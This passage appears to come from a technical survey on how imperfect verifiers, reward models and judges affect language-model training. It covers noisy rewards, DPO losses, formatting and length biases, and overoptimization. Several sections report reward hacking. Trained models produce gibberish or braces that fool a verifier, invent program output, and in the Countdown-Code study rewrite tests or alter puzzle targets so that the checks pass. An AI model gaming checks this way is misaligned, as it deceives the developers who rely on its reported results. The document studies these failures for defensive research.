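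The zero in the first row is consistent with mathematicians failing 28 to 49 per cent of accepted responses, because the two studies use different standards. A rule-based checker tests only the final answer. Mathematics benchmarks normally do the same, so they wouldn't detect a model that had learned to reason badly but still reach the right answer. This may explain why lucky guesses did so little measurable harm in the runs by Rao and colleagues.

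A verifier's error rate on a fixed set of responses can also be misleading once training begins. One verifier in the survey, which worked without reference answers, rejected 68 per cent of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A model can improve even when random errors are frequent. Suppose a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time and trains on every response the checker accepts, and each wrong response has the same 5 per cent chance of passing. As calculated above, 71 per cent of the accepted responses are wrong, but the share that is right has risen from 2 to 29 per cent. If the model learned to reproduce this mix exactly, a second round of sampling, filtering and training would raise its solve rate to 89 per cent, because each round multiplies the odds of a correct response by 1/e,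 or 20.

Now suppose the errors are systematic, so that 5 per cent of wrong responses share a flaw that the checker always misses. The first round gives the same result, with 29 per cent right and 71 per cent wrong. After that, every response the model writes passes the check, so further rounds can't improve the model. A developer couldn't tell the two cases apart from the initial error rate alone, because it is the same in both.

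Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion about random errors in online reinforcement learning. They analyse GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. A correct response earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one with probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is

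J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

In the model, accuracy rises when J is above zero, drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Noise slows learning, so training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, but it reaches the same final accuracy.

Real training stops before it reaches that limit. Gupta and Joshi report that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Rad and colleagues trained on programming tasks, scored 20.8 per cent with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 per cent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent when most were false positives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found that false positives were also more harmful in mathematics. Random false positives at a rate of 10 per cent lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 48.4 to 46.8 per cent, while false negatives at the same rate lowered it to 47.8 per cent.

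#### One kept response against a whole group

GRPO tolerates random errors partly because it also trains on the responses that the checker rejects. Out of 1,000 responses to the problem with a 2 per cent solve rate, the checker accepts 20 correct responses and 49 wrong ones, and rejects 931 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.069, so each accepted response has an advantage of +0.931 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.069, before division by the standard deviation. The advantages of the wrong responses add up to +45.6 for the 49 accepted and −64.2 for the 931 rejected. Overall, this makes wrong responses less likely, even though most of the accepted responses are wrong.

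A developer who keeps one accepted response for SFT discards all 931 refusals. A preference pair includes one of them, which is enough for random errors to cancel across many problems, but what the model learns from each problem still depends on a single verdict. The dataset is also fixed, so a second pass repeats every error. In online training, the model writes new responses each time it returns to a problem, so a random error is unlikely to recur in the same place.

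With graded scores, keeping the top response has another drawback, which is that it favours responses whose scores are inflated by the verifier's random error. Suppose real quality and this error each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 points above average, but on average only half of that lead is real quality. Averaging over a group, by contrast, dilutes random errors.

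In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show that the arrangement of random errors matters too. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on simple Python problems and flipped test results in different patterns. When they reversed every result in a group of responses, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run for flip rates up to 20 per cent, and was about 2 points below it at 30 per cent. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow somewhat larger losses.

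Flipping the results of individual responses did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 without noise. A whole-group flip reverses the direction of the update, so at a rate of 10 per cent the average update keeps 80 per cent of its original strength. An individual flip can create a contrast in a group that had none. When all eight responses to a problem are correct, an accurate checker produces no update, but if the checker wrongly rejects one, GRPO pushes that response down 2.6 times as hard as it would push a wrong response in an evenly split group. Preference pairs have the same weakness, because a problem with eight correct responses can enter the dataset only if the checker makes an error.

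Real judges can do worse than random label flips. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, accuracy peaked at 0.871. Both judges accepted over 90 per cent of correct results, but the results the smaller judge accepted were less often correct. Each figure comes from a single run.

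#### When the model can learn the error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built systematic errors into an otherwise exact checker. They used online reinforcement learning to train two models to add and subtract decimals. With the exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent. Random errors slowed the improvement but had little effect on final accuracy.

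When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, the models learned to give approximate answers. After about 50 steps, nearly every wrong answer passed, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final model worse, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

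In another experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy ended at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for clean training, because the models added the word and mostly continued to calculate properly. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent because the models began to write short programs and invent the programs' output. The damage therefore depended on the behaviour that came with the error, which an error rate doesn't measure.

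Using the exact checker once every ten steps largely prevented the stalls, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. Developers who sample their data in separate rounds could similarly check a small part of each round with a better verifier, although nobody seems to have tested this.

This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement in the literature. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. In another study, the false labels were the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the labels were false, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Lucky guesses found by drawing many samples are more like the second kind of noise, because the model's own tendencies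 determine which wrong responses appear.

The evidence for tolerance of wrong labels also comes mostly from Qwen models, which can improve on these benchmarks even with meaningless rewards. One gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, possibly because its training data had included the test problems. It gained 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, collapsed when 30 per cent of questions had reversed rewards.

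### Correct answers that the checker refuses

Rao and colleagues' formula leaves out false negatives. If the checker refuses a share f of correct responses, the chance that an accepted solution is wrong becomes

P(wrong | accepted) = (1 − a)e / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)e)

The table uses e = 5 per cent and f = 10 per cent.

| Solve rate | Accepted responses that are wrong | Refused responses that are correct |
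|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 49% |

False positives mostly affect the chosen responses on hard problems, while false negatives mostly affect the rejected responses on easy ones. A false negative only removes a usable example from SFT data, but in a preference pair it teaches the model to avoid a correct solution. Sampling more responses per problem makes such pairs more common. On a problem that the model always solves, the chance of producing such a pair is 18 per cent with two responses and 81 per cent with sixteen.

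Lee and colleagues' results suggest that pairs in which both the chosen and rejected responses are correct do little harm by themselves. The greater risk is a checker that always marks the same kind of correct answer wrong, such as fractions when the reference answer is a decimal, because training on those pairs then teaches the model to prefer one notation.

Models often adapt to such a preference with little loss in performance. In an extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. A model can adapt only if it can find a form that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model learns nothing about that subject.

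False negatives may do the most harm on hard problems. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 0.6 per cent of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49 per cent on the hardest quarter. At a solve rate of 10 per cent, raising f to 49 per cent increases the share of wrong solutions among accepted ones from 31 to 47 per cent. Rechecking rejected responses can help. In online training, sending them to a small verifier model improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each step by only 6 per cent.

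### DPO losses for noisy labels

Developers can also change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. One method, robust DPO (rDPO), assumes that a known share ε of pairs have their chosen and rejected responses swapped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε L(y⁻, y⁺) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(y⁺, y⁻) is the DPO loss for the pair as labelled, and L(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss with the labels reversed. When the loss is averaged over random label swaps, the terms for the wrong order cancel, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. Conservative DPO (cDPO) adds the reversed loss with weight ε instead of subtracting it as rDPO does, which makes the model less confident in every label.

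*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared these losses on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also tested two methods that adjust the loss for each pair separately. The paper's own method, RW-DPO, gives a pair less weight if its label strongly conflicts with the partly trained model's preference, and can reverse the label. PLC-DPO mixes each pair's loss with the reversed loss, using the model's margin to set the proportions. The table shows how often a reward model scored each trained model's responses above those of a model trained with plain DPO on clean labels.

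| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Plain DPO loses 4 points when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, even though the flips are random. Repeated training on the same errors may be one reason. Using the exact flip rate helps rDPO only partly and cDPO not at all. The two methods that treat pairs separately show no decline.

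RW-DPO and PLC-DPO don't seem to succeed mainly by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30 per cent of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and correct pairs and did just as well. Both also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage probably comes from preventing the model from fitting any pair too closely.

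These losses protect less against systematic errors. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, the label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned and true preference directions was 0.591 radians with plain DPO, 0.566 with the best of the noise-tolerant methods and 0.153 with correct labels. The results for language models in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) were somewhat more favourable. When the flips depended on the example, cDPO and rDPO lost accuracy, but less than DPO and SimPO did.

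All these tests flipped existing preference labels, and none used pairs that a verifier built from sampled responses. Lucky guesses create a different problem, because when one is preferred to an ordinary failure, both responses are wrong and swapping them wouldn't help. A method that gives less weight to surprising labels could also discard a rare correct solution to a hard problem, which may look just as surprising as a lucky guess.

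## Learned scorers and the features they wrongly reward

Reward models and judges, unlike exact checkers, have to estimate quality from the text itself. Good responses are often longer and better formatted than bad ones, so a learned scorer can reward length and formatting themselves. A feature that raises the score without making the response better is called a verifier artefact.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured several of these preferences in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took responses with a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and had each scorer compare the two versions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the feature, counting each tie as half a win. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, I can help with that!"

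| Scorer | Bold text | List | Emoji | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic, as judge | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 28.5 |

All four scorers have a strong bias toward bold text, but their biases on other features differ. Meng, Xiao and their colleagues used ArmoRM to rank the responses in most of their experiments, so its bias toward bold text may have influenced those preference pairs.

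Formatting can outweigh content. GPT-4 preferred one of two explanations of how to calculate a building's shadow, but switched to the other when it was given bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar results from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from correctness. The top-ranked reward model chose correctly in 89.0 per cent of comparisons when style favoured the better response, but in only 46.6 per cent of the benchmark's hardest comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

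People share some of the learned scorers' preferences, including one for longer responses. In a set of human votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, the winning responses averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete.

### A small length bonus as n grows

Suppose a reward model computes

score = quality + 0.3 × length + noise

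Quality, length and noise are normally distributed. Quality and length are independent and measured in standard deviations from the average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Responses average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, so an extra 100 words adds as much to the score as 0.3 standard deviations of quality.

| n | Quality of best response | Words in best | Words in worst | Pairs with the longer response chosen |
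|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 315 | 285 | 58% |
| 16 | 1.53 | 346 | 254 | 75% |
| 64 | 2.02 | 361 | 239 | 81% |
| 512 | 2.63 | 379 | 221 | 87% |

The bonus is the same in every row, but a larger n selects more strongly for everything that raises the score. At n = 512, a model could identify the chosen response 87 per cent of the time by length alone. This gives DPO the same kind of shortcut that Curci and colleagues found in pairs from two different models.

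The length bonus in this example makes selection less effective, but quality still rises with n. Quality falls only if the scorer's errors are larger among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose one response in 200 has a feature that the scorer overrates so much that the response always wins. At least one such response appears in 8 per cent of batches at n = 16, 27 per cent at n = 64 and 92 per cent at n = 512. If these responses are usually wrong, accuracy will rise at first and then fall as n grows.

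### Rising and falling accuracy on GSM8K

Yu, Wu and Block found this pattern with three reward models in *From Curiosity to Caution* (ICLR 2026). They sampled between 1 and 512 solutions to each GSM8K problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and kept the highest-scoring one. With OASST, the reward model they studied most closely, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

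OASST ranked an incorrect solution first among 1,000 solutions to a problem about laundry. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The difference between Raymond's and David's amounts is 100 pounds. The top-ranked solution is long and works step by step, but it halves David's amount instead of Sarah's, answers 50 and leaves out the required answer marker.

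Yu and colleagues correct the score by penalizing unusual responses, an approach known as pessimism. They first sample ordinary solutions to the training problems, without checking whether they are correct. They then train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each solution. The prediction error should be small for text like the training samples and large for unfamiliar text. After putting the reward and the error on a common scale, they select the response with the highest value of

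corrected score = (1 − λ) × reward − λ × prediction error

The best λ in the tests was 0.8, which gives the reward model a fifth of the weight. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best n and at n = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult tasks, mostly outside mathematics.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best n | BIG-Bench Hard: 512 |
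|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Prediction error only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the correction adds 9.6 points at n = 512 and 3.3 points at the best n. But choosing the most familiar-looking response without using the reward works nearly as well, so most of the gain comes from avoiding unfamiliar responses. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to easy problems contain the right answer but some ignore the required format, and the prediction error helps filter these out. A simple format rule might recover part of the lost accuracy with less work.

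The other two benchmarks are harder for the correction because the second network was trained only on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard at n = 512, selecting responses by prediction error and reward together gives half the accuracy of selecting by prediction error alone. A developer would therefore need some labelled problems to decide how much weight to give the reward model.

When used to build training data, the penalty for unfamiliar text could discard a rare correct solution, which is also a drawback of giving less weight to surprising labels. Yu and colleagues tested the correction only for choosing answers and didn't train a model on the selected responses.

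The correction also provably helps in a simplified setting with normally distributed features. In that setting, ordinary best-of-n falls short of the best available response by a fixed fraction, but the true quality of the response it selects still rises with n, as in the length example, so the proof explains why selection is inefficient but not why accuracy falls.

### Where the peak lies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, described the same rise and fall with a formula. They used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When a smaller model selected the best of n, the true reward followed

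true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the gain from selection and the second is the loss from the scorer's errors. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b).

With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the true reward peaks at d = 1.67, where the KL divergence is 2.78. By the usual best-of-n formula for the divergence, this corresponds to n of about 43. The true reward is 0.80 at n = 16, 0.83 at the peak and 0.72 at n = 512, so stopping early at n = 16 loses only about 0.03 in this example.

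The best n depends heavily on the scorer. Halving b to 0.15 doubles d and quadruples the KL divergence at the peak, which moves the peak from n = 43 to about 180,000. A value of n that works with one reward model may therefore be far too large for another.

DPO can show the same pattern without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two related losses to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, generally rose and then fell. When β was low enough to allow large changes from the reference model, most runs did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

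Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), fitted the results about as well as a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula. The DPO loss had little relation to the win rate, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't notice the win rate declining.

### From selection into the trained model

A scorer can learn a formatting bias from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed formatted responses from a set of 71,600 preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred lists in 51 per cent of comparisons. When they added pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5 per cent.

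A reward model trained to favour both bold text and lists picked the best of n responses from a Llama 3 model. As n grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

The training experiments started from a model that rarely used bold text. The DPO runs sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst, either in one round or in three rounds with fresh samples each time. PPO, an online method, served as a comparison. Every method used the same number of reward-model scores.

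| Model | Bold text (%) | Lists (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Three rounds raised the use of bold text far more than one round did. The AlpacaEval score also rose, but part of that improvement could come from a preference for bold text in the GPT-4 judge, which length control doesn't correct for. The reward model was deliberately biased, so an ordinary one might have a smaller effect. However, bold text and lists still became more common when Zhang and colleagues trained another Llama model using a reward model without the added pairs that caused the bias.

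When selection and training are repeated, a feature too rare to notice in the first batch can dominate a later one. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a feature that the scorer always ranks highest, and the model learns to reproduce the best-of-16 distribution exactly. The feature appears in 0.16 per cent of responses after one round, 2.5 per cent after two, 34 per cent after three and nearly all after four. Real training copies the selected distribution less exactly, but the feature can still spread this way.

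*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* measures length drift more cleanly, by comparing a model trained on GPT-4o's judgements with one trained on labels based on model size. The model trained on GPT-4o's judgements wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which Geng and colleagues suggest explains its lower length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.

Length bias can be hard to detect in the training pairs. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, earlier work found that the reward implied by a DPO model correlated only weakly with length on its training data, but substantially on responses the trained model wrote. A developer should therefore measure the length of new responses after each training round.

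### More accurate verifiers and harder optimization

Two studies of online reinforcement learning compared verifiers that differed in accuracy on a fixed test. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a small language model then regraded those the checker rejected. The researchers tried the small model with and without fine-tuning for this task.

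| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were correct, fixed test | 68% | 73% |
| Correct answers accepted, fixed test | 49% | 62% |
| Best average accuracy of the trained model | 57.3% | 55.6% |

Fine-tuning the verifier made it more accurate but made the model trained with it worse. After about 450 training steps, the model began producing answers that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish. The model's reward rose sharply while its real accuracy fell. With rules alone, the best average was 55.0 per cent.

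Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers with deceptive answers. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which misleading opening phrases fooled the verifier from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent, but lowered the rate for gibberish from 20.8 to 10.6 per cent. The verifier without fine-tuning was therefore also easy to fool, and it may have gone unexploited only because the model in training never happened upon its weaknesses.

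More accurate verifiers aren't always easier to exploit. The verifier xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier and accepted at most 1.1 per cent of deceptive answers of the main types. When Huang and colleagues trained with xVerify, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Both graded medical and scientific answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model being trained had newly gained credit. They counted a credit as false if three stronger models all rejected it.

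| Judge used in training | False credit, medicine | False credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits in total as the other judge. The two judges had seemed much closer on a fixed test against medical experts' labels, where their agreement scores were 76.3 and 80.2. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the model trained with the other judge kept improving for longer.

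Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, counted an unstated point as present, or treated a related idea as the required one. Answers also grew longer with both judges. In medicine, they became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one.

Sampling a large n makes a best-of-n dataset more likely to include high-scoring mistakes, even within a single batch and without the adaptation to the verifier that these models underwent during training. Repeated rounds then make those mistakes more common.

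### Length control

Developers can correct for length in the loss, in the scores or in the reward model. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model trained with a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio in ordinary DPO is 4 for a 400-token response and 2 for a 200-token response. Dividing by length makes both 0.01. This removes a length effect from the loss, but the model can still learn to write longer responses if the verifier keeps choosing them.

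*BA-DPO* (2026) compared several corrections for length bias on a dataset of annotators' preferences. Its own method, which learns the size of the bias during training, removed 45 to 51 per cent of the length increase that ordinary DPO caused. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the loss, removed 77 to 89 per cent but overcorrected, so the model preferred shorter responses. A third method, SamPO, produced longer responses than ordinary DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge ranked methods with longer responses higher, so we can't tell from its scores whether the shorter answers were worse.

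Results were weaker in repeated training. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), R-DPO reduced the average response length by only 6 per cent, from 1,709 to 1,613. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward before choosing pairs often failed, and the setting that shortened responses most in the first round also lowered performance.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the reward model itself. They gave it two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and trained the quality output to be uncorrelated with bold text or lists. This lowered its preference for bold text from 89.0 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53.0 per cent. Accuracy on reasoning comparisons rose from 85.1 to 89.7 per cent. Deleting all formatted pairs reduced the biases equally well but removed 57 per cent of the data and lowered accuracy. They used the corrected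 reward model to rank existing models but didn't train a new model with it.

Correcting one feature may leave others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a correction aimed at a single bias redirects optimization towards different ones.

### Several scorers and held-out scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces their independent errors but leaves any bias they share. In the length example, averaging four scorers with the same length bonus and independent noise would raise the quality of the highest-scoring of 512 responses from 2.63 to 2.84. It would also lengthen that response from 379 to 385 words, because reducing noise makes selection for length more effective. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges made similar mistakes, which suggests that shared errors are common.

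Combining different kinds of verifier can help more. Huang and colleagues combined rules with a small model that had not been fine-tuned, which improved average accuracy by 2.3 points over rules alone. But the combination accepted an answer if either verifier approved it, so it also accepted every wrong answer that the model approved.

A held-out scorer checks the results but takes no part in selection or training. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Its scores diverged from the fine-tuned verifier's at about step 450, which revealed that the model was exploiting the verifier. For a best-of-n dataset, a developer could have a second scorer grade the selected responses at several values of n and stop increasing n when its scores begin to fall.

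A held-out scorer that uses the same instructions as the training scorer can miss flaws in those instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of some content or feature, so a model could easily gain credit by adding material.

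## Cheating solutions that pass the tests: Countdown-Code

Mahmoud and colleagues relied on three stronger models to count false credits, but those models can also be wrong. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Countdown-Code* by using a puzzle that a program can check exactly. A model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test, so the researchers could count the cheating examples in a training set and then measure how often the trained models cheated. Fewer than 200 cheating examples out of 15,599 led some models to cheat most of the time, but only after a later stage of training.

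### Two files and two rewards

The puzzle comes from the game Countdown. A model must combine a few given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It receives two short Python files, one with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and the other with the test. The model returns its own version of both files.

An honest response fills in the slot. A cheating response can rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the numbers or the target to fit the model's answer. Training uses the proxy reward, which is 1 if the returned test passes. It doesn't use the true reward, which is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. A response counts as cheating if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so one that rewrites the test but also solves the puzzle counts as honest.

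In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. After several failed attempts, one trained model rewrote the test, and another changed the target to 175, which equals 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. The puzzle can be solved without cheating, since 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57.

### How the cheats entered the data

For the SFT data, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. Roughly 187 of these, or about 1.2 per cent, were cheating solutions. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though the prompt didn't ask it to.

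This procedure isn't best-of-n selection, because the responses come from a teacher rather than the model in training, and the filter evaluates each one separately instead of ranking it against others. Like Resonance, it keeps every response the checker accepts, but here a response can rewrite the checker.

Nearly every response passed the tests, so the filter hardly changed the overall share of cheats. It mainly affected the attempts that found no solution. It removed roughly 400 responses that failed the tests. If most of those were honest failures, cheats made up about a third of the unsuccessful attempts, and the filter kept all the cheats. The filtered dataset therefore contains no examples of admitting failure, and its only examples of what to do when the search fails are cheats. A stricter acceptance rule, like Sequent-Prover's checks on solver work, could have removed the cheats by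 comparing the returned files with the originals.

### Cheating that appears only in later training

Khalifa and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first ran reinforcement learning directly on each model with 4,000 new puzzles, using GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle. Then they took the models that hadn't learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on the 15,599 responses, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The table shows how often some of the models cheated, either at the end of training or at their peak.

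| Model | Reinforcement learning only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | did not learn to cheat | 85–96% |
| Qwen3-8B | did not learn to cheat | 80–90% at its peak in training |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B | did not learn to cheat | under 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | did not learn to cheat | near zero |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | about 60% | – |

The first row gives 85 per cent for ordinary sampling and 96 per cent when the model always picks its most likely next token. There is good evidence that the cheats in the SFT data caused this model's cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero.

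Right after SFT, all the models cheated at a rate close to zero, so a developer who tested them then would have found little cheating. Even if a model reproduced the 1.2 per cent exactly, a sample of 100 responses would have a 30 per cent chance of containing no cheats. The developer would need about 250 responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and would also need a way to recognize it.

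Reinforcement learning can easily find such rare responses. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, a batch of 32 puzzles with eight rollouts each contains about three cheats. GRPO reinforces these cheats most on hard puzzles. A cheat's advantage is 2.6 if it is the only one of eight responses to pass, but 0.4 if six honest solutions also pass. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the share of puzzles solved honestly fell as cheating spread.

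A low starting rate is a poor guide to when this will happen. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters could cheat on programming problems, and recorded the first step at which at least half the rollouts cheated. One model cheated more often than another at the start but reached that point later, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different steps. Using more rollouts per prompt could make this happen sooner, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare cheat. Presenting easy problems first also led to earlier cheating than many other orderings.

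Nobody knows why Llama 3.1 8B resisted, though Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in its earlier training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found large differences between model families, but there Qwen3 was the resistant one. Qwen3 models learned to cheat very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After SFT on 371 examples of cheating, and with prompts that didn't ask for exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds of exploit in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen3 32B in fewer than 5 per cent. Since Qwen3-8B cheated readily in Countdown-Code, a model family that seems safe on one set of tasks may not be safe on another.

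### The share and the number of bad examples

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the resistant models resisted only because they had seen too few cheats. They built SFT datasets of 2,000 responses, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats, and trained three small models on each. The table shows the models' approximate cheating rates after reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% (100 cheats) | 10% or 20% (200 or 400 cheats) |
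|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

More cheating solutions led to earlier cheating in all three models and a higher final cheating rate in two. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheating solutions is the cause. But when the total number of solutions is fixed, the number of cheating solutions rises with their share, so this test can't separate the effects of number and share.

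Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20 per cent in one experiment, after training on about 187 cheats among 15,599 responses, but reached 80 per cent in the other, after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. The smaller number of cheats led to more cheating, which suggests that their share of the data matters. However, the larger dataset also had eight times as many honest solutions, and a model that can solve more puzzles has less to gain from cheating. That may also be why Qwen2.5-3B cheated less after SFT on any of these mixtures than with reinforcement learning alone, where its rate reached 60 per cent.

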